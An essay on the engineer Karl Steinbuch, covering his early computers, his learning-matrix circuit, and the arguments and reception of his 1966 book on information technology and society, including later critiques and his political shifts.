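# Karl Steinbuch's "Die informierte Gesellschaft" (1966) on computers and society

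## Steinbuch's work on computers and learning machines before 1966

Karl Steinbuch (1917–2005) was a West German physicist and communications engineer who helped build early computers, designed one of the first learning circuits and later became a bestselling author on technology and society. His book *Die informierte Gesellschaft* ("The Informed Society") appeared in Stuttgart in 1966 with the subtitle "History and Future of Communications Engineering". Steinbuch used communications engineering (*Nachrichtentechnik*) to mean the engineering of sending, storing and processing signals, which included computers as well as telephones and radio. In the book he argued that machines that transmit, store and process information would reshape society, and that people would have to think more scientifically to benefit.

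### An engineer in industry

Steinbuch was a baker's son from Cannstatt, near Stuttgart. He began studying physics in Stuttgart in 1938, and the army called him up a year later. According to KIT-Archiv, the Karlsruhe university archive that keeps his papers, he served in France and Russia and took his doctorate in 1944 while on leave from the front. His thesis was on the rotation of symmetrical bodies suspended in viscous fluids. He had joined the Nazi Party. In the last phase of the war he developed direction finders for the navy and then worked on a one-man torpedo.

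After some years as part-owner of a radio shop and as a freelance physicist, Steinbuch joined Standard Elektrik Lorenz (SEL), a Stuttgart telecommunications firm, in September 1948. He ran laboratories and development there for ten years, working first on amplifiers and later on electronic switching. By his own account, his most important work at the firm was the system he set up in 1956 and 1957 to automate orders and dispatch for Quelle, a large mail-order house. SEL's sales brochure *Elektronischer Rechenautomat ER 56* (April 1961) described it as the largest commercial data-processing system in the world up to that time, and the first to run entirely on transistors. The system did only this one job, and users could not freely program it, according to *Mitbegründer der Informatik* (2017), a press release for his centenary from KIT, his old university.

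Steinbuch had pressed for transistors since 1954, when computers still ran on vacuum tubes and spent much of their time under repair. In their obituary *1917 Karl Steinbuch 2005*, Widrow, Hartenstein and Hecht-Nielsen (2005) credit him with leading the development of the ER 56, which they call Europe's first fully transistorised digital computer. A tribute for his eightieth birthday in the computing-centre newsletter RZ-Mitteilungen (1997) makes the same claim. SEL called the ER 56 only the first German general-purpose computer of this kind, and this smaller claim is safer because the company had a commercial interest in making the larger one.

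The German word for computer science, *Informatik*, also dates from these years, but the discipline seems to have taken its name from French, so Steinbuch's connection to it is less direct than many tributes to him suggest. Steinbuch and Helmut Gröttrup, a colleague at SEL, coined the word, and Steinbuch (1957) used it for automatic information processing in *Informatik*, an article for the company magazine. Fakultätentag Informatik (1998), the association of German computer science faculties, reports in its anniversary history that until 1968 the word existed in Germany only as an SEL trademark for electrical machinery. When German officials and professors then needed a name for the new university subject, they followed the French *informatique*, and SEL gave up its claim to the word for academic use. *Ueber das neue Studienfach Informatik* (1970), an early article on the subject, also notes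 that people generally traced the name to French.

In 1958 Steinbuch moved to the technical university in Karlsruhe, where he held a chair until 1980. The university did not own a computer. His institute started out in an attic and two apartments, according to its own history, ITIV's *Es ist nicht genug, dass man etwas erfindet*. The professorship was nominally for telephone and wire communications, but Steinbuch turned it towards information processing, and by 1960 he had a separate research group working on automatic pattern recognition.

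### Cybernetics and the problem of programming

Steinbuch was drawn to pattern recognition by cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines using the same concepts. The American mathematician Norbert Wiener named the field in 1948. A thermostat and a warm-blooded animal both keep a temperature steady by measuring it and correcting the error, and for a cybernetician this common loop matters more than what each is made of. The historian Aumann (2007), in *Kybernetik als technisch bedingte Wissenschaft und als wissensbasierte Technologie*, stresses that researchers built machines as models to understand organisms and also studied organisms to build better machines.

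Steinbuch had a practical reason to look to organisms. In a lecture at Karlsruhe in June 1959, he said that the main difficulty with automata was writing their programs. Programming numerical work had become routine, but nobody had even a working hypothesis about how to program tasks such as translating a text into grammatical sentences or finding new mathematical laws. He proposed a machine that would find the necessary steps itself. It would hold an internal model of its surroundings, try out possible actions on the model, and carry out only the action that produced the desired result there. He conceded that the small memories then available limited such machines to simple surroundings, but he saw no obstacle in principle because memories were growing quickly.

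### How the learning matrix worked

Steinbuch's first attempt at such a machine was the learning matrix (*Lernmatrix*), an electrical circuit that learns to link sets of features to meanings. He described it in the journal *Kybernetik* in 1961. He modelled it on the conditioned reflex studied by the Russian physiologist Ivan Pavlov, whose dogs learned to salivate at a signal that had repeatedly accompanied food.

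The circuit is a grid. Lines running one way stand for features, lines running the other way stand for meanings, and at each crossing sits a connection that can change its state. Steinbuch distinguished two phases of operation:

1. In the learning phase (*Lernphase*) the circuit receives a set of features, which he wrote {e}, and at the same moment the meaning b that belongs to them. The connections along the line for b change accordingly, and they keep their new state.
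2. In the recall phase (he called it *Kannphase*, roughly the phase in which the circuit "can") it receives only one half of the pair. Given the features {e}, it returns the meaning b. Given b, it returns {e}.

This example, which is not Steinbuch's own, illustrates the principle without the electrical details. Suppose that four photocells each detect whether one corner of a small square of paper is dark. The circuit has to learn two meanings, the letter L and a forward slash.

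| Meaning | Top left dark? | Top right dark? | Bottom left dark? | Bottom right dark? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Slash | no | yes | yes | no |

During the learning phase the operator puts an L under the photocells and switches on the line for "L". The grid stores yes, no, yes, yes along that line. The operator then does the same with the slash.

For recall, the operator puts down an L whose bottom right corner is printed too faintly to register. The photocells output yes, no, yes, no. The circuit compares this input with each stored line and picks the meaning with the most agreements. L agrees in three places and the slash in two, so the answer is L. If the top left corner is also too faint, the input becomes no, no, yes, no. The slash then agrees in three places and L in only two, so the circuit wrongly picks the slash. The circuit also works in reverse, so switching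 on the line for "slash" brings back its stored pattern of no, yes, yes, no.

Nobody had to write a rule for what an L looks like, which appealed to Steinbuch because he saw programming as the bottleneck. The same hardware could learn other signs from other examples. But the grid compares positions rather than shapes, so an L too far to the right would produce a different pattern. Handwriting is full of such variation. According to Aumann, researchers at a German colloquium in 1972 still had no practical method for reading it, and they saw the main problem as reducing each sign to features that stay constant from one writer to the next.

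A working Lernmatrix from 1969 survives at the Center for Art and Media (ZKM) in Karlsruhe. According to ZKM's *Lernmatrix*, photocells in one module read the five vowels in upper and lower case, and 200 relays in a second module learn and recognise them, even when they do not exactly match the letters learned.

Steinbuch expected the circuit to do much more than read vowels, and listed speech recognition, the decoding of garbled signals and the retrieval of stored information among its uses. He also regarded it as a model of the human mind. He argued that the senses compress a large volume of signals into the little that reaches consciousness, and that the matrix did something similar when it reduced many features to one meaning. He also hoped it would help fill a gap in the information theory of the American mathematician Claude Shannon, which measures the quantity of information but does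 not account for its meaning. Later he and his co-workers joined two or more matrices into a larger unit that could adapt to its surroundings according to a given scale of values.

### Why the circuit never reached the market

Steinbuch had begun this work at SEL, and after his move to Karlsruhe he stayed on as a paid consultant. The firm wanted exclusive patents and a product it could mass-produce. In August 1960 he wrote to one of its directors that the learning matrix was a "magic wand for learning processes", but admitted that he could hardly point to an immediate application. A year later he proposed that SEL take over the whole project and set up a small laboratory for it, where long-term research could be done without deadlines.

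SEL's management had decided to cut back long-term developments of this sort, and in November 1961 it told Steinbuch that it could no longer promise effective support and that he was free to look for another industrial partner. SEL's lawyers continued to handle his inventions and helped him obtain a patent on the learning matrix in 1965. But no other company wanted to develop the circuit because, as Steinbuch himself had noted in 1960, nobody could say what it would be sold for.

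Digital computers meanwhile overtook the learning matrix. When Steinbuch's institute developed an adaptive controller for industry in 1968 and 1969, the researchers used the matrix as the conceptual model for training it but ran the controller as a program on a digital computer. By about 1970 the institute had stopped trying to build the matrix in hardware because it had proved unsuitable for practical use. In 1971 Steinbuch claimed little more for the matrix than that it was among the earliest developments of its kind.

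Opinions differ widely on the scientific worth of the learning matrix. Friedrich L. Bauer, a mathematician and computing pioneer, told Aumann in an interview that it was utter humbug and crudely mechanistic. The biologist Bernhard Hassenstein accepted that it contained a new idea but rejected the view that it could model memory or intelligence. Aumann sides with the critics on this point, arguing that Steinbuch had never studied physiology in depth and modelled mental functions as he imagined them to be.

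Engineers have judged the matrix more kindly. Bernard Widrow of Stanford, who had invented a rival learning circuit called ADALINE, invited Steinbuch to California in 1964, and the two published a comparison of their designs the following year. In their obituary of Steinbuch, Widrow and colleagues treat the matrix as a pioneering artificial neural network, a system of simple connected units that learns by adjusting its connections. They say it remained obscure abroad because Steinbuch published in German. Friendship colours that tribute, and a paper on the matrix had appeared in English by 1963. Still, their verdict is compatible with the harsher one, since a circuit can be a poor account of the brain and a respectable early learning device. Steinbuch invited the harsher judgement by insisting that the matrix was also a good account of the brain. When neural networks came back into fashion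 in the mid-1980s, German researchers took their ideas from the United States and did not refer to him.

The matrix had more influence through the people involved with it. Steinbuch supervised 29 doctoral theses in the 1960s on character recognition, adaptive systems and related subjects. His meetings on learning machines, which began in July 1960, brought together engineers from universities and companies. Aumann regards these meetings as the origin of the West German pattern recognition research community.

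### From engineer to public advocate

Steinbuch became widely known through *Automat und Mensch* ("Automaton and Human"; Steinbuch, 1961), which set out for general readers what he thought cybernetics implied about people. He wrote that all we observe of mental functions is the intake, processing, storage and output of information, and that nothing suggests explaining them requires assumptions beyond physics. From this he derived what he called the thesis of cybernetics, that the arrangement and physical interaction of an organism's parts can, in principle, completely explain its life and mental processes. In his view, every subjective experience corresponds to a state of the organism that physics can describe.

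Steinbuch's main evidence came from engineering. Machines had begun to do things that everyone had until recently thought only living beings could do, and his simplest example was the learning matrix. He wrote that brains and computers have almost nothing in common in substance or structure, and resemble each other only in that both accomplish things we call mental. He did not think the thesis belittled human beings, since no engineer could match the brain's reliability and efficiency.

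Aumann considers this reasoning circular. Steinbuch had built the matrix according to his own idea of how a brain links signals, then offered it as evidence that brains work that way. The American critic Mortimer Taube had made the same complaint about cybernetics in general, saying that its practitioners "discovered" what they had already assumed. The objection is sound against any claim about how the brain works. It is weaker against the more modest claim that a physical device can learn to attach a meaning to a pattern, and that this ability therefore requires nothing non-physical. That claim covers only one ability, however, and Steinbuch extrapolated from it to all of mental life.

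*Automat und Mensch* sold well. A second edition followed within two years, with the subtitle changed from "On Human and Machine Intelligence" to the more guarded "Cybernetic Facts and Hypotheses" (Steinbuch, 1963), and a third came out in 1965. The book also made Steinbuch enemies. In a 1977 assessment quoted by Aumann, the Viennese computer pioneer Heinz Zemanek wrote that the praise and the attacks together had given Steinbuch a mission and drawn him into a literary battle, which brought him a popularity very unusual for a professor of engineering. Zemanek thought Steinbuch was fighting a contradiction. Humanities scholars, the media and much of the educated public relied on technology for their comfort while rejecting it in principle, and they thought it quite normal for a cultivated person to know no mathematics or physics.

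Zemanek, a sympathetic colleague, admitted that the learning matrix had not delivered what "all of us" had hoped for. His explanation fits how Steinbuch spent his time after *Automat und Mensch*. Steinbuch left more and more of the active research to his staff, gave many lectures and broadcasts on cybernetics, and in *Die informierte Gesellschaft* made the case for science and technology to the general public.

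## What the 1966 book argued

In *Die informierte Gesellschaft*, Steinbuch described how communications technology and information theory had developed up to his own time, and ended with what he called "thoughts on long-range forecasting". The communication scholar Michael Schmolke (1974), in *Informierte Welt*, considered the account of past and present accurate. He found some scepticism in Steinbuch's writing about the future, but thought Steinbuch was fundamentally convinced that an explosion of scientific knowledge was opening a new epoch for humanity, and that this was good.

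Steinbuch wrote at the outset that "Information is the beginning and foundation of society" (p. 7). This claim explains why an engineer's history of signalling could express such large hopes. If he was right, a better way of handling information alters what holds a society together, unlike other technical improvements such as a better engine.

### The argument in outline

Laid out as premises and a conclusion, Steinbuch's case runs as follows:

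1. Society depends on information.
2. Machines now multiply people's capacity to transmit, store and process it.
3. Explaining mental processes requires no assumptions beyond physics, so scientists can study thinking and deciding as they study anything else.
4. People can therefore run society more rationally than before, provided that they give up fixed ideologies and build a new ethics.

Steinbuch wanted people to replace fixed world views with beliefs that science could correct. He called this *Ent-Ideologisierung*, or de-ideologisation, and thought it both necessary and possible. According to *Zukünfte* (2015), the historian Elke Seefried's study of futures research, he believed that people in earlier ages had few insights secured by experience and made do with mystical interpretations. These grew into ideologies, ways of thinking typical of a particular group, which he thought the growth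 of science had made obsolete. *The (dis)informed society* (2020), an article from the Swiss university ZHAW, summarises the society he expected to result, in which information would be everywhere, communications technology would promote objectivity, and rational decisions would guide what people did.

Few people would dispute the first premise. Schmolke himself accepted that industrial societies above a certain density of population and volume of production cannot survive without technical means of communication. But a society can depend on a technology without being directed by it. Schmolke cites the nineteenth-century writer Robert Prutz, who held that printing did not cause the growth of literature, and that people invented it because the intellectual state of the world had made such a means necessary. Similarly, the sociologist Jochen Steinbicker writes in *Zur Theorie der Informationsgesellschaft*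 (2011) that researchers studying the effects of computers soon found that these depended mainly on the social and institutional setting. The same computer may make one ministry more open and another more secretive, so the spread of computers is not enough to support Steinbuch's conclusion.

### Four developments towards a scientific age

Steinbuch looked for that further support in the history of ideas and in world politics. Near the end of the book, and "at the risk of sounding solemn", he conjectured that humanity stood at a decisive turning point. It was passing from an "irrational, pre-scientific age" to a rational, scientific one, and four developments were together pushing it that way:

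- Psychoanalysts had discovered that reason can analyse the unconscious.
- Cyberneticians had discovered that explaining mental processes requires no assumptions beyond physics.
- Modern transport and communications were confronting different cultures with one another.
- Nuclear weapons had made it politically necessary to dismantle ideologies.

Each of the four apparently exposes to criticism something that people had long shielded from it, whether their own motives, the human mind, the customs of their culture or their political creed. But the four do not support the conclusion equally well.

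Steinbuch's appeal to psychoanalysis is odd, because he wanted society to think as physicists do. The philosopher Karl Popper had already argued that no conceivable observation could refute psychoanalysis and that it was therefore not a science. It also does poorly by Steinbuch's own test. According to Seefried, he held that a statement is true if it regularly makes accurate forecasts possible, but psychoanalysts were better known for explaining behaviour afterwards than for predicting it.

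Steinbuch claimed more for cybernetics in *Die informierte Gesellschaft* than he had in *Automat und Mensch*. He now called the physical explanation of the mind a discovery rather than a thesis. Nobody had explained a mind in physical terms in the meantime, and his best example was still the learning matrix. The thesis may well be true, but in 1966 it was a research programme with a few early results.

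Contact between cultures can weaken dogma, because people who meet neighbours with other firm beliefs may begin to see their own as one set among several. But they may also hold on to their own more tightly. Schmolke points to studies in which audiences were selective about what they read and watched, especially when their inner balance was at stake. People who do this can live among many cultures and learn little from any of them.

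The argument from nuclear weapons differs in kind from the other three because it concerns what ought to happen. Steinbuch mainly had in mind doctrines that proclaimed one people or race superior, which could lead to total annihilation in an age of nuclear weapons. That danger is a good reason to abandon such doctrines, but it does not ensure that people will do so. By 1966 the United States and the Soviet Union had both had nuclear weapons for well over a decade, and neither had given up its ideology.

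The passage carried particular weight in West Germany, twenty-one years after the end of Nazi rule. Seefried suggests that cybernetics attracted Steinbuch, a former Nazi Party member, partly because it seemed politically clean. Its way of thinking about steering society owed nothing to the racial and organic theories of the interwar years and appeared to come from technical reason alone.

### Whether more information makes people better informed

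Steinbuch's argument that better machines would lead to a more rational society depends on an assumption about what people do with information. He explained the connection most clearly two years later, in a passage of *Falsch programmiert* that Heyder (1968) quotes in *Auf falschem Kurs in die Zukunft?*. He wrote that computers calculate faster than people, store more and make better methods of calculation usable. People could therefore study rationally many problems they had traditionally regarded as irrational, and the computer would act "like a catalyst of the Enlightenment".

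This is plausible for problems that were out of reach only because the arithmetic took too long. A planner who can work through a hundred timetables in an afternoon is more likely to find a good one than a planner who can manage two. But many people are badly informed for other reasons, and sending more signals does not by itself make them better informed. Steinbuch had some of the knowledge needed to see this, since he knew that Shannon's theory leaves out meaning.

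Rainer Kuhlen, an information scientist at Konstanz, develops this point in his article *Information in der informierten Gesellschaft* (1987). He argues that something is not information for me if I already know it or have no use for it. In his view, knowledge becomes information only when someone needs it in a particular situation, and making it usable usually takes work. His example is Sputnik, the satellite that the Soviet Union launched in 1957 to the surprise of the West. All the knowledge needed to judge whether Soviet engineers could build a satellite was publicly available, but it was widely scattered, and nobody at the time had managed to put it together.

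Kuhlen lists four things that a person needs in order to use information well:

- a substantial stock of knowledge about the subject;
- the readiness to admit gaps in that knowledge, and the ability to recognise what is missing;
- familiarity with the relevant sources and the skill to use them;
- the judgement to see which new knowledge matters and to apply it to the problem at hand.

A larger and faster store of documents most directly helps people use sources. It does much less for those who see no gap in their knowledge or cannot tell relevant findings from irrelevant ones. Schmolke adds that people also have limited time and capacity to take in information.

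Kuhlen denies that private happiness and public welfare necessarily rise with the amount of information available. He counts this among the lessons of the debates on political planning in the 1960s, when Steinbuch was writing. Yet he insists that when an action affects other people, they can accept it as rational only if it is based on information. A manager, for example, should not pick a new export market because he likes to spend his holidays there. On this view, information is necessary for rational action but not sufficient. Steinbuch's argument needs information to be nearer to sufficient, and he tried to supply what was missing with de-ideologisation and the new ethics.

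### Whether physics can supply a new ethics

Even if cybernetics could completely explain, in physical terms, how a person decides, that would not establish what the person should decide. A neurologist who understood every signal in the brains of a torturer and a nurse would still need some further reason to prefer the nurse. Philosophers since David Hume in the eighteenth century have pointed out that statements about what is the case do not, by themselves, imply any statement about what ought to be.

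Steinbuch's own case against racial ideologies illustrates the gap between scientific facts and values. Physics and military science show that a war between nuclear powers could destroy everyone. This is a reason to give up doctrines that lead to such a war only if people want humanity to survive, and that wish does not come from physics. The argument persuades because nearly everyone has the wish already.

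A defender of Steinbuch could answer that the physical premise serves only to deny that the mind and its convictions lie beyond the reach of science. Researchers may then examine the factual claims on which moral and political views rest, such as the claim that one race is naturally superior to another, and show that they are false. This work is useful, and de-ideologisation requires it, but removing bad reasons does not settle what the new ethics should contain.

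Seefried reports that Steinbuch expected the final mark of a "rational" thought process to be that computers could reproduce it, and that he recommended computer-supported rationality for future systems of values as well. A computer can work out what a set of values implies and reveal contradictions in it, but these checks would not rule out a cruel set of values that was consistent.

By 1968 Steinbuch had made concessions on this point. Heyder reports that he then asked that any future system of values serve human life, do justice to the facts and be achievable in a historical process. Scientists can help with the facts and perhaps with achieving such a system, but the demand that values serve human life is itself a value judgement. Steinbuch also wrote that human beings set the standards and goals, and that the world of the rational offers no substitute for faith. These statements are more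 careful than his 1966 hope for an ethics free of ideology, and are hard to reconcile with it.

It is also doubtful that Steinbuch had freed himself from ideology. Seefried places him in the technocratic conservatism of the late 1950s and 1960s, which combined enthusiasm for technical progress with traditional values, and she finds that his fixation on technology became almost ideological. His definition of ideology does not guard against this, because anyone can sincerely regard his own convictions as open to correction and his opponents' as fixed. Any procedure Steinbuch named for telling the two apart already favoured the natural sciences.

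### Forecasting a society that keeps learning

Steinbuch believed technology would be the strongest cause of change in the coming decades, and that society therefore had to look further ahead. From 1966 he described futures research, the organised study of possible futures, as an emerging scientific activity. He wanted researchers to gather and connect facts without proclaiming goals. They would need ideas from intelligent individuals and critical discussion among experts, but he expected large computers to make the decisive contribution by linking the facts. He was impressed by Olaf Helmer and Theodore Gordon's Delphi study, which had questioned experts about future developments in several rounds.

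Popper had raised a logical objection to this kind of forecasting, so better computers do not remove it. The philosopher Hermann Lübbe restated it in *Die Nähe des Unbekannten*, a lecture given after Popper's death in 1994. We may know a great deal about the future, but we cannot know now what we will only find out later, because then we would know it already. Future knowledge will change how people live and work, and nobody can predict the changes that depend on it. Lübbe concludes that the future of an information society is unpredictable in principle.

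Steinbuch's own premises strengthen the objection. The more science and information drive social change, as he argued they do, the harder it is to predict the direction of that change. In a village where people farm as their grandparents did, new knowledge changes little, so next year will resemble this one.

Lübbe also describes the planning of a new university in Dortmund in the second half of the 1960s, in which he took part. Experts advised building a campus outside the city, with institutes and libraries grouped around a central building where people would run into one another. After the planners had spent the first 120 million marks, expert opinion changed, and the fashionable advice was to put institutes on vacant plots in town. The planners had used the best information available. Lübbe argues that rational action requires both information and assumptions about the world that hold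 good for a while, and that in a fast-moving society new information overturns those assumptions ever sooner.

Steinbuch called Popper's argument only "half right". He agreed that nobody can predict the future exactly, but thought that well-founded or probable statements were possible, particularly about technology. Because technical innovations take a long time and a great deal of money to develop, he argued, a well-informed observer can see them coming.

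This is a good reply for techniques that already exist. West German television, which is not Steinbuch's example, shows how well it holds. According to figures in Schmolke's article, the country had 8.37 million registered sets at the end of 1963 and 13.67 million at the end of 1967, an increase of about 1.3 million a year. Someone who projected that rate forward six years, using only what was known in 1967, would have expected 21.6 million sets at the end of 1973. The actual number was 17.27 million. The forecast would have been right about the direction but about a quarter too high, because growth slowed as more households already owned a set.

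Nobody can tell from such a line what will be invented next or how people will use it. Steinbuch's reply also fails to cover his boldest forecast, that humanity would pass from an irrational age to a rational one, because that forecast concerns what people will believe. Beliefs have no development budget or construction period, and they can change within months or stay the same for centuries. Seefried judges that he relied on rather general arguments here and did not examine in depth how anyone could know the future. She adds that he regarded the computer's power to connect facts as central to futures research, but ran no computer simulations himself and mostly extended single trends in computing.

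### An informed society and an information society

Steinbuch's informed society uses information technology to understand itself and to act rationally, a standard that a society may fail to meet. The title is easily confused with "information society", a term that became far more common. An information society is one whose economy and daily life depend heavily on producing and processing information, whether or not its members are well informed.

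Four years before Steinbuch's book, the economist Fritz Machlup calculated how much of the national product and employment came from producing and communicating knowledge, in *The Production and Distribution of Knowledge in the United States* (1962). Steinbicker explains that Machlup defined this activity broadly, including schools, research institutes, the media, printing works and information technology, as well as raising children at home, on-the-job training and the wages that students gave up while they studied. He put its share of American gross national product at almost 29 per cent for 1958. According to Reinecke (2010), Machlup introduced the term "knowledge industry", and his data became a source for social scientists such as Peter Drucker and Daniel Bell, who predicted that technology and scientific knowledge would play a growing part in social change.

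A government could use Machlup's method, but not Steinbuch's argument, to measure how much a country spent on knowledge. The method did not measure whether the spending left anyone better informed. Printing a horoscope counted toward the total just as printing a medical textbook did, and the total could rise while citizens understood less about how their country was governed.

Steinbuch's emphasis on machines was less usual in the 1960s than it now seems. Steinbicker traces the idea of the information society in that decade to the economics of knowledge, a Japanese debate that produced the term itself (*johoka shakai*), and theories of deep structural change in industrial society. None of these centred on the computer. He dates the close association between the information society and the new information technologies to about 1976, ten years after Steinbuch built a popular book around the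 connection.

In 1987 Kuhlen sharpened the contrast, writing that people who spoke of the information society mostly meant an *informatisierte* ("informatised") society, where information and communication technologies had penetrated almost every area of life. Such a society might bring prosperity and free time, or equally mass unemployment, total surveillance or endless entertainment. He wanted the term to mean an *informierte* ("informed") society instead, where access to information lets citizens make their own decisions and obliges those in power to justify theirs on request.

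This is close to Steinbuch's ideal, but Kuhlen understood rationality differently. Steinbuch looked for a thought process that a computer could reproduce. Kuhlen also asked for efficient use of means, but he tied rationality to transparency, so that the people a decision affects can follow the reasons for it. In one of his cases, a works council that has to approve new computer workstations needs information it can use to agree or refuse, and he noted that councils often did not get this information. A correct calculation by management's computer would not meet his standard if the council could not examine it.

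Kuhlen doubted that West Germany was moving towards the informed society. The federal government's information programme for 1974 to 1977 had listed better information for citizens as its fourth political aim, but officials had neither ideas nor money for that aim when they carried out the programme. The government directed the programme for 1985 to 1988, which had a budget of about one billion marks, mainly at building a commercial market for specialist information.

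## How readers responded and how Steinbuch changed his mind

*Die informierte Gesellschaft* quickly became a bestseller. Schmolke attributes this to Steinbuch being a respected scientist who could write clearly, and to his subject suiting a society that was sure of its success and beginning to think about its future. Rowohlt issued a paperback in its rororo series from 1968 and reprinted it several times. Steinbuch wrote fifteen books. According to KIT-Archiv, some had large print runs and were published in several languages.

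The book impressed politicians most, but it also reached young scientists. According to Schmolke, many of these readers took it as the programme of a new Enlightenment inspired by cybernetics. Researchers on mass communication held similar views. The Dutch scholar Hendricus Johannes Prakke thought that society was bound to benefit from free and plentiful public information. Schmolke, deliberately exaggerating, summed up the mood of those years as a belief that more information means faster progress. Steinbuch therefore succeeded partly by telling readers what they were already inclined to believe.

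### Steinbuch among the futures researchers

Steinbuch took up futures research in the mid-1960s, when, according to Seefried, the subject was being widely discussed. She groups the decade's futures researchers by their style of thought and places Steinbuch among the "empirical-positivist" ones, close to the American physicist Herman Kahn. Kahn had worked out scenarios of nuclear war at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US government, and later extrapolated world trends to the year 2000. Both men trusted rational analysis and computers to predict the future more or less correctly, and they wrote for a wide public.

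Steinbuch defined futures research narrowly. He counted only work that used tested procedures and logic, especially mathematics, to reach statements that were certain or probable. He admired the Delphi study but did not consider opinion polls of the general public part of the field's core.

Seefried contrasts Steinbuch with the political scientist Ossip Flechtheim and the writer Robert Jungk, whose approach she calls "critical-emancipatory". The Nazis had persecuted both. Flechtheim, whose father was Jewish, joined the Communist Party in 1927 and left it around 1933. The police briefly arrested him in 1935 for his work with a socialist resistance group, and he fled to Geneva and later to the United States. He had already begun to doubt Marx's view that history necessarily moves forward, and the Nazi murder of the Jews and the bombing of Hiroshima led him to rethink it entirely. In an essay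 published at the end of 1945, he proposed a science of the future called "futurology". He thought the world could move towards freedom and equality, collapse into new wars that would end civilisation, or, most probably, slowly reach a global balance.

Steinbuch wanted researchers to observe the future from a distance and leave goals to others. Flechtheim and Jungk thought that research should help people bring about the future they wanted. Their approach had links to the Critical Theory of the Frankfurt School, according to which history shapes both researchers and the facts they observe. If that is right, nobody can achieve the distance Steinbuch demanded. If a government asked how many power stations the country would need in thirty years, a researcher of Steinbuch's kind would project the demand for electricity. One of Jungk's kind would also ask who had decided that demand should keep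 growing, and whether the people living near the power stations had agreed.

The second researcher asks a question that the first one misses, but asking it does not make forecasts more accurate. In September 1945 Flechtheim predicted that the United States and the Soviet Union would fight an atomic war in the second half of the 1950s, and that it would destroy civilisation in the northern hemisphere.

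People at the time did not always see the two camps as opposed. In his 1968 review of Steinbuch's next book, Heyder grouped Steinbuch with Flechtheim and the sociologist Richard Behrendt as scholars who wanted planners to consider the development of human communities as well as technology. He had some reason to, because Steinbuch had by then moved closer to Flechtheim's side.

### The attack on German philosophy in 1968

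Heyder was reviewing *Falsch programmiert* ("Wrongly Programmed"), a 175-page polemic. In it, Steinbuch asked why West Germany was falling behind the United States in technology, why its education system was so bad and why anti-democratic forces were gaining ground. He answered that "the German problem is wrongly programmed intelligence". He thought Germans had enough diligence and courage, but that their philosophy was miserable.

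He called this philosophy the *Hinterwelt*, a world that people imagine behind the real one. In his account it had grown out of Romanticism and political reaction and had long served throne and altar. He accused it of three things:

- It led people to waste their strength and hopes on something beyond reality instead of living successfully and peacefully in this world.
- It kept society from thinking seriously about its future.
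- Its adherents controlled education, publishing and appointments, and used this control to keep out rival ways of thinking.

Steinbuch's gravest accusation concerned the Nazi period. He argued that German philosophers had cut the link between thought and action, and with it the sense of responsibility, by assigning mind and body to separate worlds. Harmless family men, he said, had signed deportation orders as correctly as they had once signed delivery notes for children's milk. He blamed professors whose ways of thinking had led "seamlessly" to National Socialism, and called them *Kathedermörder*, murderers at the lectern. He added that the same minds were still at work in West Germany.

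Steinbuch had himself belonged to the Nazi Party. He wrote that "we all" had failed to dispute the legitimacy of the Nazi authorities, but he mainly blamed a kind of philosophy that he did not share. Many German professors did support the regime, so his past does not make the accusation false. It does count against his explanation that rational thinkers offer seducers fewer points of attack, because he was a physicist who had joined the party and developed weapons for its war. One case cannot refute a claim about a general tendency, but to support his claim, Steinbuch would have needed to show that physicists and engineers had resisted the Nazis more often than philosophers had.

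### Machine intelligence and the cybernetic state

Steinbuch also accused the *Hinterwelt* of placing human beings on a pedestal and so removing them from scientific study. He quoted the zoologist Konrad Lorenz, who said that surgeons save thousands of lives a year with bowel operations only because nobody reveres the bowel. Lorenz thought people were too proud to study their own social behaviour in the same way, and therefore faced the atomic bomb with no more sense than any other animal species.

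This view of human pride lay behind Steinbuch's defence of intelligent machines. He wrote that a generation earlier, everyone would have called difficult calculation or translation intelligent. Critics replied that a machine can do only what its builder programmed it to do. Steinbuch answered that the same is true of people, and that programming an automaton for skilled work differs only superficially from training an apprentice. If intelligence had to arise without communication with the outside world, he argued, humans could not be called intelligent either.

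His answer meets the objection as the critics put it, because people learn from others too, but it does not show that the machines of 1968 were intelligent. A good apprentice can apply what he has learned to a job the master never mentioned, and may notice when an instruction makes no sense. When people stopped calling calculation intelligent, they may have been changing the standard to exclude machines, but they may also have learned that calculation takes less intelligence than they had supposed.

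In 1968 Steinbuch saw the computer as a catalyst of the Enlightenment, and he wanted schools and government to change accordingly. He thought education should rest on logic, semantics and cybernetics, so that people could act sensibly in unforeseen situations. For government he proposed a "cybernetic state", in which officials would rationalise every function to perfection, but only to serve goals that people had consciously set. The word cybernetics comes from the Greek for helmsman, and Steinbuch wrote that the helmsman of political events is the human being. This distinguished his model from the sociologist Helmut Schelsky's "technical state", in which practical necessities replace political decisions.

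A human helmsman is an improvement on Schelsky's state, but Steinbuch's formula leaves open which people decide. He wrote that where everyone suffers from wrong decisions, everyone has the right to take part in deciding. He declared himself a democratic socialist and wanted society to control raw materials, sources of energy and the means of communication, since taxpayers had to step in anyway when private owners failed. A thermostat can hold a room at 20 degrees, but it cannot settle a quarrel between one person who wants 18 and another who wants 23. Steinbuch's principle gives everyone a say, but it likewise does not explain what a cybernetic state should do when citizens want incompatible things.

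Heyder raised no such objections. He wrote that the "courageous cyberneticist" was right and had charted the course more or less correctly, and he recommended the book to anyone who found the intellectual horizons of past centuries too narrow for the present. His review consists largely of approving quotations, so it is better evidence that reform-minded readers welcomed the book than that its arguments were strong.

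Seefried is more suspicious and finds Steinbuch's overture to Jungk's side hollow. She notes that his appeals for participation and critical thinking date mainly from 1968 and 1969, when he was courting the Social Democratic Party (SPD), and that he spoke at a conference of its Bavarian branch. He also began asking researchers for "desirable futures" and concrete social utopias that people could criticise, although he had earlier told them not to proclaim goals. At the same time, he insisted on sober, quantitative analysis and warned against romanticism about the future.

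### The break with the left

The overture failed. In 1969 Steinbuch clashed openly with Jungk and with critical students. He then withdrew from futures research networks and said publicly that he no longer trusted the SPD. Seefried suggests that he may also have been disappointed at not becoming a minister in the government formed that year.

In 1969 and 1972, Steinbuch wrote open letters to that government's chancellor, the Social Democrat Willy Brandt. He demanded more respect for the law and more reason at the universities. Many newspapers printed the letters, which drew a lively response from readers and started a dispute at Karlsruhe over whether professors should engage in politics.

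Steinbuch's break with the SPD took longer than Seefried's summary implies. According to KIT-Archiv, he was still advising an SPD working group on research policy in 1971, which is some evidence against the view that he had courted the party only to gain office. He moved to the Christian Democrats (CDU) in 1972. Seefried describes a move towards the CSU, the CDU's sister party. The two accounts are compatible because the CSU runs only in Bavaria and Steinbuch lived in Baden-Württemberg.

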